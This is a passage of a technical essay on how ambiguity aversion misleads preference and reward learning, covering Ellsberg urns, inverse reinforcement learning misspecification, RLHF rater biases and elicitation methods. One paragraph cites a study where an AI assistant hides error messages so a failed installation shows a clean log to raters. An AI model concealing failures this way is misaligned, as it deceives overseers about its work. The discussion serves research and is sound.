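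These mistakes lead to conflicting advice. Given only a price of 30 for a bet on red, a learner that fits beliefs would advise paying 70 for a bet on black, while a learner that fits utility would advise paying 30. The learner that fits utility is right about black, but it gives the wrong value for every bet in the table with a known chance.

### How large are the errors for ordinary people?

The chooser with the two urns is much more averse to ambiguity than most people. The table compares her with the smooth chooser and with the Dutch panel's median and lower-quartile estimates for events that participants think 50% likely. It assumes a prize of 100 and linear utility.

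| Person | Her value for either colour | Learner's value for the other colour, if it fits beliefs | Learner's r, if it fits utility | Learner's value for a known 90% chance, using that r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooser with the two urns | 30 | 70 | 0.42 | 83 |
| Dutch lower quartile | 37 | 63 | 0.30 | 86 |
| Smooth chooser with k = 0.05 | 41 | 59 | 0.22 | 87 |
| Dutch median | 47 | 53 | 0.08 | 89 |

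For the median participant, the errors are only a few points and would often be hard to distinguish from ordinary noise. They are much larger for the most ambiguity-averse quarter, although part of the spread in the Dutch estimates is measurement error. For people who prefer unknown odds, the errors are in the opposite direction, and a learner that fits utility would classify them as risk-seeking.

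Averages also hide how much the learner's answer depends on which events it sees. A typical member of the averse Dutch group treats an event she thinks 75% likely like a known 42% chance, and an event she thinks 25% likely like a known 28% chance. A learner that knew her beliefs and fitted utility to her choice about the 75% event would find an r of 0.67 and estimate that a known 50% chance of 100 is worth 12 to her. If it used the 25% event instead, it would find an r of −0.09 and estimate that the same chance is worth 53. If her utility is linear, the correct value is 50.

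The mistakes do no harm when the person knows all the odds, both in the recorded choices and in those the learner must predict. A maxmin or smooth chooser then has a single prior, so she maximises expected utility. The mistakes also do no harm when nothing is uncertain, as when someone chooses between two dishes she has often eaten. If only the recorded choices have known odds, the learner can still make wrong predictions. For example, it would correctly infer from bets on the known urn that the person's utility is linear, but would then value a bet on red from the unknown urn at 50 instead of 30.

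A less obvious safe case is a maxmin chooser whose bets all win on the same colour. If every bet, past and future, pays more on red than on black, she always evaluates it as if the chance of red were 0.3. A learner that mistakes this for her actual belief will still predict her choices correctly.

### Which wrong assumptions are safe in general?

Misspecification is a gap between how people choose and how the learner assumes they choose. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which gaps leave the inferred reward sound. They suppose that the learner has unlimited data and finds a reward function that would produce the observed behaviour under its assumed rule. The assumption is robust to a gap if every reward function the learner could find in this way is good enough. They use two standards for "good enough". The stricter one requires the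 inferred reward to rank all policies as the true reward does, where a *policy* gives the probability of each action in each situation. The weaker one requires only that both rewards have the same best policies. They proved the following:

- If the learner assumes that people always choose the best action, it is not robust to any misspecification, even by the weaker standard.
- If it assumes the logit rule, it meets the stricter standard only when its sole mistake is a wrong β.
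- With the logit rule, it meets the weaker standard if the person takes every action some of the time and the best actions most often.

A wrong β is harmless because halving β has the same effect on behaviour as halving every reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this to handle a person who chooses more or less randomly than the learner assumes. Rescaling rewards can't account for ambiguity aversion, because no scale makes known odds better than unknown ones for both colours.

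Skalse and Abate do not study ambiguity. In their framework, each action's consequences have definite probabilities, although the learner may have the wrong ones. Their longer article, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), cites Ellsberg as evidence that people are sensitive to risk. Their results still help explain the urn choices. Suppose someone replaces five red balls in the known urn with black ones, so that a bet on red from it is worth 45. If the unknown urn has an even chance of red, the best action is to bet on that urn. But the chooser values the unknown urn at only 30 and takes the known urn most often, so the learner loses even the weaker guarantee.

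What the learner infers instead depends on which reward functions it considers. Skalse and Abate note that if a person takes every action some of the time, some reward function explains her behaviour perfectly under the logit rule. If the reward can depend on the action as well as the money, the learner can conclude that she enjoys drawing from the known urn. Suppose β is 0.1 and she picks the original known urn over a bet on the unknown one 88% of the time. A learner that assumes even chances for both urns explains this with a bonus of 20 for using the known urn. This fits her choices perfectly, but it predicts wrongly once someone opens the unknown urn and shows her 50 balls of each colour. She is then indifferent between the urns, while the learner still adds the bonus for the original known urn.

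### Can a nearly correct assumption go badly wrong?

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate found that a learner whose odds are nearly right is not guaranteed to infer a reward that leads to nearly the right behaviour, though they had presumed in 2023 that it would. They measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when both rank all policies alike, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. If the learner's assumed odds differ at all from the odds the person uses, no bound below 0.5 on this distance holds for every possible reward function, and they describe 0.5 as very large. The same is true if the learner is slightly wrong about how much the person discounts future rewards.

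Suppose, for example, that someone bets on the colour of one ball and the learner assumes red and black are equally likely. Rewards of 1,000 for red and −1,000 for black then have an expected value of zero, as do rewards of zero for both, so the learner cannot tell from the choices which rewards are right. If the chooser acts on a 0.51 chance of red, the first pair has an expected value of 20 and the second still has zero. Larger rewards of opposite sign would make this difference arbitrarily large. A maxmin chooser acts on a 0.3 chance of red for one bet and a 0.7 chance for another, so any single probability the learner assumes is wrong for at least one of the bets.

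Skalse and Abate also proved that when the assumed rule is continuous, as the logit rule is, a tiny change in the observed behaviour can make the inferred reward almost the opposite of the true one. The danger is greatest for someone who seems nearly indifferent, because a shift from 51% to 49% is small but reverses the implied preference. Ellsberg choices make people look nearly indifferent. If a person takes "red" 90% of the time and "black or yellow" 88% of the time, the best-fitting probability of choosing "red" over "black" is 51%, so the learner concludes that she thinks black slightly less likely than red. If the two figures swap, the best-fitting probability becomes 49%, and the learner concludes that she thinks black slightly more likely, even though her ambiguity aversion is the same.

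These results describe the worst case over a very wide range of reward functions. An analyst who knows that the person cares only about money, and prefers more of it, can exclude a reward of −1,000 for a colour, which limits the errors to the sizes calculated above. Skalse and Abate accept that such restrictions might make some of their results less severe, but warn that the true reward must remain among the candidates. There is a real risk of excluding it when the candidates come from a theory the person does not follow.

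Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They also prove that a small departure from the assumed rule can cause an arbitrarily large error, but their construction changes the person's behaviour at exactly the actions in the data, which is unlikely to happen by chance. Under a further condition, the expected squared error in the reward is at most proportional to the average gap between the person's real and assumed choice probabilities. The condition is roughly that once increasing the reward for something has made an option less attractive, increasing it further never makes that option more attractive. In their experiments, including those with real human demonstrations, small gaps did not lead to large errors.

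Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues do not establish whether the condition usually holds, and that their measure of error can be small even when two rewards rank policies in opposite orders. If the bound does apply, it is reassuring mainly when aversion is mild. With β at 0.1, someone who values the unknown bet at 47 takes the known urn 57% of the time, while a learner that has the right utility and assumes even odds predicts 50%. For the chooser who values it at 30, the figure is 88%, and because the bound grows with the gap between actual and predicted choices, it guarantees much less.

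Simulations also suggest that the kind of mistake matters. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with known rewards and various biases to check what a learner inferred. A learner that treated biased people as noisily rational could do worse than one that ignored their behaviour and kept its prior. One bias was pessimism, which inflates the probability of bad outcomes. With the right amount of pessimism, a person would treat an even chance of 100 as a 0.3 chance, and so value red and black at 30 each. But she would do the same with the known urn, so pessimism resembles ambiguity aversion only when all the odds are unknown.

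A learner can make a related error about which options a person considered. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) describe a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because she never notices the cheaper pack. A robot concludes that she likes flashy packaging and paying more. They found that some mistakes of this kind are harmless on average, while others push the robot towards the opposite of the true reward. Ambiguity aversion could mislead the robot in a similar way. If the shopper saw both packs but avoided the cheaper one because she knew nothing about its quality, the robot would still conclude that she likes the packaging.

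### Do uncertain decisions reveal preferences better?

Uncertainty can help a learner, because people reveal more when they must weigh one danger against another. Laidlaw and Russell (2021) proved a result of this kind in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*. In their main example, a doctor decides whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Treating a healthy patient incurs a loss of *c*, and failing to treat a sick one incurs a loss of 1 − *c*. A doctor who minimises expected loss treats the patient when the probability of a heart attack is at least *c*. The learner knows this probability for each patient, so it can find *c* by observing the probability at which the doctor starts treating.

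If tests always settled the diagnosis, every probability would be 0 or 1. Any doctor would treat the sick and send the healthy home, so the learner could infer nothing about *c* from her decisions. When some cases are uncertain, the learner needs at most about ln(2/δ) / (*d* × ε) decisions to estimate *c* to within ε with probability 1 − δ, where *d* measures how common cases are near the switching point. If the probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, then *d* is 1, and 74 decisions are enough to estimate *c* to within 0.05 with 95% confidence.

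The result assumes that the doctor and the learner know the same probabilities, and that the doctor uses them to minimise her expected loss. Laidlaw and Russell also allow for doctors who ignore some of the evidence, such as a test result, but these doctors still minimise expected loss among the decision rules they consider. Laidlaw and Russell acknowledge that real people may not follow expected utility, and leave other theories to future work.

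A doctor who does not know the odds can mislead the learner. Suppose *c* is 0.2, so that a missed heart attack is four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. She takes the learner's probability as her best guess, but allows the true one to be up to 0.1 higher or lower, and chooses the action with the smaller expected loss in its own worst case. At a best guess of 0.14:

- Treating is worst if the probability is 0.04, which gives an expected loss of 0.96 × 0.2 = 0.192.
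- Not treating is worst if the probability is 0.24, which gives an expected loss of 0.24 × 0.8 = 0.192.

She therefore switches at 0.14, and the learner concludes that *c* is 0.14 and that she considers a missed heart attack about six times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. Observing more of her decisions would only make the learner more confident in the wrong number. In this example, the error disappears if she considers both mistakes equally bad, because her caution about each then cancels out. Otherwise, the learner exaggerates how bad she considers the worse mistake. Laidlaw and Russell are right that uncertainty is necessary to learn this trade-off, but their method recovers it reliably only if the doctor treats the odds as known.

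### What is known about the people who train language models?

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters often cannot tell whether an answer is correct, so ambiguity aversion could affect which answers they reward. No published study appears to have tested this. The term "preference ambiguity" can mislead here. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, uses it for tasks with no single correct preference, as when one user wants a detailed answer and another wants a short one.

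The theory on this subject mostly assumes that people are not ambiguity-averse. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study raters who see only part of what an AI did. In their example, an AI assistant installs software and can hide error messages, so an installation could fail and still leave a clean log. They model the rater as having one belief about what happened and choosing by the logit rule, applied to expected reward under that belief. They acknowledge that the logit rule is false in practice and suggest that future work could examine other models of the rater.

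Suppose the rater in their example is ambiguity-averse. A successful installation is worth 100 to her, and she thinks the chance that a clean log means success could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7. Under maxmin, she values the clean log at 30, so she prefers a log that shows a partial success worth 40. A learner that assumes she thinks success is 50% likely infers that she values the partial success at more than half of a full one. It would then reward the AI too highly for partial results that raters can see.

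The closest experiment concerns raters' beliefs about the AI they are training. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, asked people to compare videos of a self-driving car. In each of 15 pairs, one video showed faster driving that could end badly if the car copied it imperfectly, and the other showed slower, safer driving. Some participants first watched the car drive well, some watched it drift across lanes and crash, and the rest watched neither. After attention checks, the analysis included 46 people in each group. Those who had seen the crashes favoured the safer driving more than those who had seen good driving. The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from those who had watched neither video.

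The experiment shows that raters respond to how well they expect the AI to perform, but it does not show how they respond when they do not know what to expect. Dandekar and colleagues model each rater as imagining one definite level of skill for the AI. They also kept only answers given with extremely high confidence, to exclude participants who were confused or rushing. This filter is reasonable for their purpose, but it could also remove the cases in which ambiguity matters most. A direct test would tell one group the car's exact failure rate and give another group a range with the same midpoint.

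Other studies have found that feedback penalises expressions of uncertainty. According to *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), annotators in preference datasets tend to reject text containing phrases that weaken a claim, though they do not favour phrases that strengthen one. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that the accuracy of reward models falls by 22.6% on average when the correct answer expresses uncertainty. These results need not reflect ambiguity aversion. An ambiguity-averse rater could prefer an answer that says it has a 70% chance of being right to a confident answer of unknown reliability, because the hedged answer gives known odds. Raters may penalise hedged answers because they find them less useful, or because they take confidence as a sign of knowledge.

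Raters are also inconsistent in ways that developers do not fully understand. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) finds that the typical annotator in two datasets of human ratings, PRISM and PluriHarms, routinely treats similar prompts differently. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes that working conditions may shift many raters' judgements in the same direction. Ambiguity aversion could add to both problems, because a rater who avoids whichever answer she cannot check may seem to contradict herself to a learner that uses only the content of the answers. To test this, researchers would have to record what raters knew about each answer's chance of being right, as well as which answer they preferred.

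## Which questions let a learner separate values from ambiguity attitude?

If a learner knows only that someone values a bet on red at 30, it cannot tell whether she thinks red is unlikely, dislikes risk or dislikes unknown odds. These explanations predict different values for other bets, so a learner that can choose its questions can often find out which is right.

### Known odds first

Under maxmin, a person who knows all the odds has only one prior to use, so she maximises expected utility. Gilboa and Schmeidler begin their proof with this case. Her choices among lotteries with known odds determine her utility function, up to scale and origin, and her choices with unknown odds then determine her set of priors.

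A learner can ask its questions in the same order. Compare the chooser with the two urns, whose utility is linear, with someone who has the same priors but whose utility is the square root of the money she receives:

| Bet with a prize of 100 | Worth to the linear chooser | Worth to the square-root chooser |
|---|---|---|
| Known even chance | 50 | 25 |
| Known 30% chance | 30 | 9 |
| Red from the unknown urn | 30 | 9 |
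| Black from the unknown urn | 30 | 9 |

The known bets explain why the second person looks far more averse to ambiguity when judged by the unknown urn alone. She finds a sure 9 as good as a known 30% chance of 100. If the utility of nothing is 0 and the utility of 100 is 1, her utility for 9 is therefore 0.3. Her price of 9 for red then means her lowest chance of red is 0.3, the same as the linear chooser's.

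In the smooth model, choices with known odds also determine utility up to scale, but that scale and k, the measure of ambiguity aversion, affect choice only as a product. Neither number has a definite value until the analyst picks a unit, and Dembo and colleagues give this as a main reason the smooth model is hard to test.

The choice of utility unit can change who seems more ambiguity-averse. Suppose one person has linear utility and another has square-root utility, and both have a k of 0.05 when the utility of 100 is set at 100. If the analyst sets the utility of 1 at 1 instead, the first person's k is still 0.05 but the second's is 0.5. The predictions for each person stay the same, but a learner that compares k across people, or averages it over a population, is partly measuring its own choice of unit.

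### Matching probabilities

A *matching probability*, the known chance of a prize that a person finds as good as winning it if some event occurs, avoids this difficulty. Suppose the chooser can win 100 if red comes out of the unknown urn, or 100 with a known chance p. Under maxmin, the two bets are equally good when:

0.3 × U(100) + 0.7 × U(0) = p × U(100) + (1 − p) × U(0)

This holds at p = 0.3 whatever U(100) and U(0) are, as long as she prefers 100 to nothing. Her matching probability for black is also 0.3. The two add up to 0.6, and the shortfall of 0.4 from 1 measures her ambiguity aversion. The square-root chooser gives the same answers, so the learner never has to ask how much either of them values money.

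*Ambiguity attitudes in a large representative sample* contains a theorem that matching probabilities capture ambiguity attitudes, and Baillon and Emirmahmutoglu (2018) extended it in *Zooming in on Ambiguity Attitudes*. Their test does not assume a particular model of ambiguity, or that the person maximises expected utility when she knows the odds. If she is neutral to ambiguity, she treats an event she thinks is 40% likely like a known 40% chance, however she feels about 40% chances. Her matching probabilities then equal her beliefs, so those for an event and its opposite must add up to 1.

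The shortfall can still depend on the prize. The smooth chooser with k = 0.05 matches each colour at 0.41 when the prize is 100, a shortfall of 0.17, but at 0.49 when it is 10, a shortfall of 0.02. The maxmin chooser's shortfall is 0.4 for any prize. Repeating the question with a larger prize therefore helps to tell the models apart. It is also a sensible precaution. *Utility-Level-Dependent Ambiguity* (2026) describes people whose weighting of events varies with how good the bets are overall, and for them an attitude measured with small sums may not carry over to large ones.

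The shortfall also doesn't show how much of the aversion comes from the person's taste and how much from how little she thinks she knows. *Eliciting ambiguity with mixing bets* (2019) proposes offering people a bet on an event, a bet against it, and a mixture that carries no ambiguity. More averse people accept the mixture on a wider range of terms, but according to the paper, separating attitude from perception takes additional assumptions. With an urn of 100 balls, an experimenter can partly fill this gap by telling the person that between 30 and 70 of them are red. If she then matches red at 0.4, and takes the stated range at face value, her α under α-maxmin is 0.75, because 0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.4. This approach doesn't extend to events like next year's stock market, for which nobody can state such a range.

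### Events outside the laboratory

A learner can assume that a person finds red and black equally likely when drawing from an urn, but it cannot assume this about the outcomes of an election or changes in a share price. Without knowing the person's belief, it cannot tell whether a matching probability of 0.3 is low. Adding the matching probability for the opposite event solves this problem, because the person's beliefs about the two events must add up to 1. *Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2019) credits a 2018 method by Baillon and co-authors with measuring attitudes to natural events while controlling for beliefs the experimenter cannot see.

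But a learner who asks only about one event and its opposite can miss likelihood insensitivity. Someone might match a 25% event at 0.35 and a 75% event at 0.65. These add up to 1, so she appears neutral, though she overvalues the first bet and undervalues the second. To detect this, the learner needs at least three events that together cover every possibility, like the three ranges of the stock index in the Dutch panel.

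Suppose a person's matching probability is always 0.1 plus 0.6 times her belief. The learner knows that her answers follow a straight line of this kind, but not the two numbers or her beliefs:

| Event | Her belief (hidden) | Matching probability | Matching probability of the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.58 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Sum | 1.0 | 0.90 | 1.50 |

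1. Her beliefs in the three events add up to 1, and her beliefs in their opposites add up to 2. The two sums of matching probabilities therefore differ by exactly the slope of the line, 1.50 − 0.90 = 0.6.
2. The first sum is three times the constant plus the slope, so the constant is (0.90 − 0.6) / 3 = 0.1.
3. Each event and its opposite add up to 0.8, a shortfall of 0.2.
4. The learner can now work backwards to her beliefs. For event A, (0.22 − 0.1) / 0.6 = 0.2.

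Six answers therefore separate her aversion, insensitivity to likelihood and beliefs, none of which the learner knew beforehand. The straight line is an assumption that may fail for very unlikely events. Baillon and Emirmahmutoglu tested such events with 99 students and a bag of tickets numbered from 1 to 200. The students did not know how many tickets the bag held or which numbers were on them. Each chose a few numbers. Some then compared winning €300 if one of their numbers was drawn with winning €300 at a small known chance, while others could lose €300 that they had just received. About a third of the students were close to neutral. The rest valued the numbers more highly one at a time than together. A straight line with a positive constant predicts this, but the experimenters' method did not require a straight line.

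A learner that asks only yes-or-no questions and halves the remaining range each time needs about seven questions to find one matching probability to the nearest percentage point, so it needs more than forty for the table above. The noisy answers in the Dutch panel suggest that it should repeat the questions to average out mistakes, which would take several times as many.

### Measuring utility when the odds are unknown

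Matching probabilities do not measure utility, which a learner needs to measure to infer what people value. Asking about bets with known odds measures utility only if people maximise expected utility when they know the odds, and often they do not. *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown* (Wakker and Deneffe, 1996) introduced the *tradeoff method*, which avoids this assumption and works even when neither the person nor the learner knows the odds.

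In one of their experiments, people imagined choosing between two foreign investments whose returns depended on which of two candidates won an election. The experimenters gave no probabilities, saying only that candidate 1's party had done better in the past but was running a poor campaign.

| | Candidate 1 wins | Candidate 2 wins |
|---|---|---|
| Common investment | 80 | 100 |
| New investment | 10 | ? |

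Each person filled in the amount that would make the two investments equally good. The experimenters then replaced the 100 with that amount and asked again, until each person had given four answers. The answers of 13 finance researchers averaged about 215, 345, 503 and 709 thousand German marks.

Treat these averages as one person's answers, and let *w* be the weight she gives to a win by candidate 2:

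1. Her first answer means that *w* × U(215) + (1 − *w*) × U(10) = *w* × U(100) + (1 − *w*) × U(80).
2. Rearranged, *w* × (U(215) − U(100)) = (1 − *w*) × (U(80) − U(10)).
3. By the same steps, her second answer gives *w* × (U(345) − U(215)) = (1 − *w*) × (U(80) − U(10)).
4. The right-hand sides are the same, so U(215) − U(100) = U(345) − U(215).

The weight has cancelled out, so the amounts 100, 215, 345, 503 and 709 are equally spaced in utility, and the learner can give them the values 0, ¼, ½, ¾ and 1. The gaps between the amounts grow from 115 to 206, so extra money is worth less to her the more she has.

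The chooser with the two urns shows how the method separates utility from ambiguity attitude. In her version, red replaces candidate 2, black replaces candidate 1, and 30 and 0 replace 80 and 10. The first question asks what she must win on red, with nothing on black, to match a bet that pays 100 on red and 30 on black. Both bets pay more on red, so she values both at a 0.3 chance of red. She answers 170, because 0.3 × 170 = 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 30 = 51. Her next two answers are 240 and 310. An expected-utility maximiser with even odds and linear utility would answer 130, 160 and 190. Both sequences have equal steps, which correctly shows that both people have linear utility. The steps differ in size, 70 against 30, because the two people weigh the colours differently.

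This works only if every bet pays more on the same colour. Suppose the learner starts from 0 instead of 100. The first comparison then includes a bet that pays nothing on red and 30 on black, which the chooser values as if red had a 0.7 chance. Her answers are 30, 100 and 170. Because the first step is 30 and the later ones are 70, the learner would conclude that extra money matters more to her when the amounts are small, although her utility is linear. Wakker and Deneffe show that if the ranking of events by payoff stays fixed, the method is valid under several theories in which people weight events by how good their results are, including Choquet expected utility.

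The tradeoff method is not exactly valid for the smooth model, in which no single weight applies to all the bets. The smooth chooser's answers to the questions that start from 100 would be about 158, 224 and 293. Her steps of 58, 66 and 69 suggest slightly curved utility, though her utility is linear too. Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2013), in *Source-Dependence of Utility and Loss Aversion*, used this difference between the models to test them. They extended the tradeoff method to cover losses, and measured the utility of 75 students once with an urn of five red and five black balls and once with an urn of unknown contents. They could not reject the hypothesis that utility was the same for both urns, which favours models such as maxmin that put ambiguity aversion into the weights. But the method would distort the smooth chooser's utility only slightly, and a small sample might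 miss the distortion.

Wakker and Deneffe also asked people about lengths of life after surgery, and compared their tradeoff method with a standard one based on known odds. In the tradeoff results, the utility of 11.3 years was on average a quarter of the way from that of 6 years to that of 31.5. People who maximised expected utility would therefore find a sure 11.3 years as good as a 25% chance of 31.5 years and a 75% chance of 6. The 20 people who answered this question, each with figures from their own earlier answers, wanted on average a 54% chance of the longer life. Wakker and Deneffe suggest that people overvalue certainty and pay too much attention to probabilities when asked to state one. If so, a learner that relied on such questions would greatly overestimate how fast the value of extra years declines.

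The tradeoff method has its own weaknesses:

- It takes one more question than the standard methods for the same number of utilities, and each question compares two uncertain options.
- Each answer becomes part of the next question, so mistakes accumulate. If they are independent and equally large, the error in the ninth amount is about three times the error in the first.
- A person can avoid thinking by adding the same amount every time. Sixteen of 81 people did this, and their answers are identical to those of someone with linear utility.

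The answers in both studies were also hypothetical, because the effects of curved utility appear only with large amounts, and Abdellaoui and colleagues could not find people willing to risk losing such sums. People have little reason to think hard about answers that have no consequences. Five of the 54 people in the surgery experiment gave answers that broke the rule that more is better, and Wakker and Deneffe excluded them and eight others. Real payment would create a different problem, because each answer becomes a prize in the next question, and a person who noticed this could overstate her early answers to get better offers later. A learner can at least check for consistency by changing one of the two fixed amounts, asking what the other must be for the person's first answer to stay the same, and then repeating the remaining questions. The person should give the same amounts as before.

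### How many answers does each theory need?

A more flexible theory fits more people but takes more data to learn. Basu and Echenique (2020), in *On the falsifiability and learnability of decision theories*, measured the flexibility of three theories. They imagine a theorist who wants to convince an editor. She cannot tamper with people's answers but can choose the questions, and the editor suspects that she chose questions where any answers would fit her theory.

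Suppose a person with linear utility answers two questions. The first offers a choice between a sure 40 and a bet that pays 100 if red comes out of the unknown urn. The second offers the same choice with black in place of red. Taking the sure 40 both times contradicts expected utility, because red and black cannot both have a chance below 0.4. Maxmin can explain all four possible pairs of answers, so these two questions cannot refute it. The *Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension*, or VC dimension, of a theory is the number of questions in the largest questionnaire that the theory can explain however the person answers. Any longer questionnaire has some pattern of answers that would refute the theory.

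Basu and Echenique assume throughout that people are neutral to risk and answer without error:

| Theory | VC dimension with 10 states | With 20 states |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | at most 10 | at most 20 |
| Choquet expected utility | 252 to 1,025 | about 185,000 to 1.05 million |
| Maxmin expected utility | infinite | infinite |

For expected utility, the dimension grows linearly with the number of states, and with ten states, any eleven questions could refute the theory. For Choquet expected utility, it grows exponentially, because the theory allows a separate weight for every combination of states. For maxmin, it is 2 with two states and infinite with three or more. A set of priors over two states is a range with two ends, but over three states it is a region that can have any number of corners. Each question can then test a different corner, and the set can be chosen to include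 or exclude that corner to fit the answer.

To predict a person's answers to new questions of the same kind with an error rate below ε, and to succeed with probability at least 1 − δ, a learner needs a number of answers roughly proportional to (VC dimension + ln(1/δ)) / ε. With ten states and both ε and δ set to 0.05, this formula gives at least 19 times as many answers for Choquet expected utility as for expected utility. For maxmin with three or more states, no number of answers guarantees success for every possible person and every way of drawing the questions.

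*Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (2019) analyses a learner that picks the preference disagreeing least with a person's noisy answers. Under suitable conditions, its estimate approaches her true preference as the answers accumulate, even if the VC dimension is infinite. If the dimension is finite, there is also a single bound for everyone on how many answers this takes. A learner that assumes maxmin may therefore still approach her true preference, but we cannot say in advance how many questions it will need.

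It can also restrict the theory. Basu and Echenique point out that limiting the number of corners in the set of priors makes the dimension finite. Known facts can also limit the set. Ellsberg's three-colour urn has three states, but everyone knows that a third of the balls are red, so if a maxmin chooser accepts this, a range for the chance of black describes their whole set of priors. Nunez and Schneider (2024), in *On the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension and Learnability of the Hurwicz Decision Criterion*, studied a much simpler rule, which values an option by a weighted average of its best and worst results. They proved that it is learnable and gave a fast algorithm that either finds the weight or shows that the rule does not fit. But different models suited different people in the portfolio experiment, which suggests that no single simple rule will describe everyone.

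Basu and Echenique's figures also describe questions that arrive at random and allow only two answers. A learner that adapts each question to the last answer, as the researchers did in the Dutch panel, can do much better. When utility is linear, two prices are enough to find a maxmin chooser's range of probabilities for the urn. The infinite dimension matters more for a learner that cannot choose its questions, such as one learning from a shopper's past purchases.

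### Acting when several utility functions still fit

A learner often has to act before it has asked enough questions. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, observe that most methods then pick any reward function that fits the data and treat it as the true one. They propose keeping every reward function that fits, the *feasible set*, and choosing the action whose worst loss over that set is smallest. If the learner computes that this loss is too large, it needs more feedback before it can act safely.

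The same idea can be applied to the person who values a bet on red at 30. Suppose the learner considers three explanations, and its task is to estimate what two other bets are worth to her:

| Explanation | Known even chance of 100 | Black from the unknown urn |
|---|---|---|
| Linear utility, and she thinks the chance of red is 0.3 | 50 | 70 |
| Even odds, and risk aversion with r = 0.42 | 30 | 30 |
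| Linear utility, and maxmin with chances of red from 0.3 to 0.7 | 50 | 30 |

A learner that picked the first explanation arbitrarily could overvalue black by 40. The cautious estimates are the midpoints, 40 for the known bet and 50 for black, with worst errors of 10 and 20. If an error of 20 is too large, the learner should ask about black. If she says 30, the first explanation is ruled out. The other two still disagree about the known bet, so asking about that bet would distinguish them. Until then, the learner's estimate of 40 for the known bet matches none of the explanations. Lazzati and Metelli prove that, in general, the safest reward function to use need not be one that fits the data.

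Their guarantee holds only if the true reward function is in the feasible set. The kinds of feedback they list, from expert demonstrations to comparisons, all assume that people judge options by expected reward, with at most some random error or a limited departure from the best choice. If the person is ambiguity-averse, this assumption can make the learner falsely confident. Suppose the learner assumes even odds and a power function for utility, and is told that red and black are each worth 30. Only the utility function with r = 0.42 fits, so the computed worst loss is zero and the learner stops asking questions, even though it undervalues a known even chance of 100 by 20. To avoid this, the learner has to include ambiguity attitudes among its candidates from the start, so that the feasible set contains pairs of a utility function and a set of priors. The set is then larger and the computed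 losses are higher, so the learner asks the question about known odds that it would otherwise have skipped.

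## How have learning algorithms modelled ambiguity-averse people?

Robotics researchers have built the most complete method for learning from ambiguity-averse people. They call it *risk-sensitive inverse reinforcement learning*, but it can also represent ambiguity aversion because it models a person as considering a set of probabilities rather than a single one. In *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, Singh, Lacotte, Majumdar and Pavone used it to predict how ten people would drive behind an erratic car.

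### Worst-case costs

Engineers usually describe a person's behaviour as an attempt to keep costs low. Singh and colleagues assume that she judges each action by its highest expected cost over a set of probabilities, which they call her *risk envelope*. Since a cost is a negative utility, this is maxmin expected utility with linear utility. The model exactly fits the chooser with the two urns, with an envelope in which the probability of red runs from 0.3 to 0.7.

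The rule comes from finance, where analysts call it a *coherent risk measure*. In 1999 Artzner and colleagues proved that a way of scoring uncertain costs takes this form exactly when it meets four conditions:

- An option that never costs more than another never scores higher.
- Adding a fixed cost to an option raises its score by that amount.
- Doubling every cost doubles the score.
- Two options held together never score more than the sum of their separate scores.

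The second and third conditions correspond to Gilboa and Schmeidler's certainty-independence, and the fourth corresponds to uncertainty aversion, because it implies a preference for hedging.

### How each action narrows the set

In the simplest version, the learner is given the person's costs and must infer her set of probabilities. It starts with every possible probability and rules some out with each action it observes.

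Suppose the chooser can buy any number of tickets that each pay 1 if a ball from the unknown urn is red. The tickets get dearer as she buys more, so that x tickets cost x²/200 in total. If the chance of red is q, her expected profit is xq − x²/200, which is highest when x = 100q. Her worst case for red tickets is a chance of 0.3, so she buys 30. The learner then works backwards:

1. Buying exactly 30 tickets is best at a chance of 0.3 and at no other, so 0.3 is the probability she acted on.
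2. At that probability, her expected profit is 30 × 0.3 − 4.5 = 4.5.
3. Because 0.3 was her worst case, no probability in her set can give these tickets an expected profit below 4.5. Their expected profit is 30q − 4.5, so the learner removes every q below 0.3.

If she can buy black tickets on the same terms, she buys 30 of those too. The learner then rules out every chance of red above 0.7, so it has identified the whole set from two purchases.

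With three or more outcomes, several assignments of probabilities usually pass the first step, and the learner cannot identify which one she used. It picks the one that gives her action the highest expected cost, and removes only those that would make that cost higher. It therefore never removes probabilities that are in her set, though it may keep some that are not. The learner finds each cut by solving a linear program, which is fast.

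Singh and colleagues proved that with unlimited observations from a full range of situations, the learner eventually predicts the person's actions exactly. The proof requires costs that curve upwards with the action, as the ticket price does. It guarantees that the learner's predictions in those situations will be correct, but not that the learner will find the correct set. In a simulation with three outcomes, about 20 observed decisions brought the estimated set close to the true one.

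These guarantees also assume that the person never makes a mistake. If the chooser once bought 40 red tickets by accident, the learner would permanently rule out every chance of red below 0.4.

### Learning costs and probabilities together

The learner usually does not know the person's costs either. Singh and colleagues write the cost as a weighted sum of features, such as how far a driver falls behind the car ahead. The expected cost then contains the probability of each outcome multiplied by the weight of each feature. A linear program cannot handle products of two unknowns, so the researchers treat each product as a single unknown.

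Suppose a driver acts on a 0.7 chance that the car ahead will brake, and gives a weight of 0.8 to avoiding a crash and 0.2 to keeping up. The products are:

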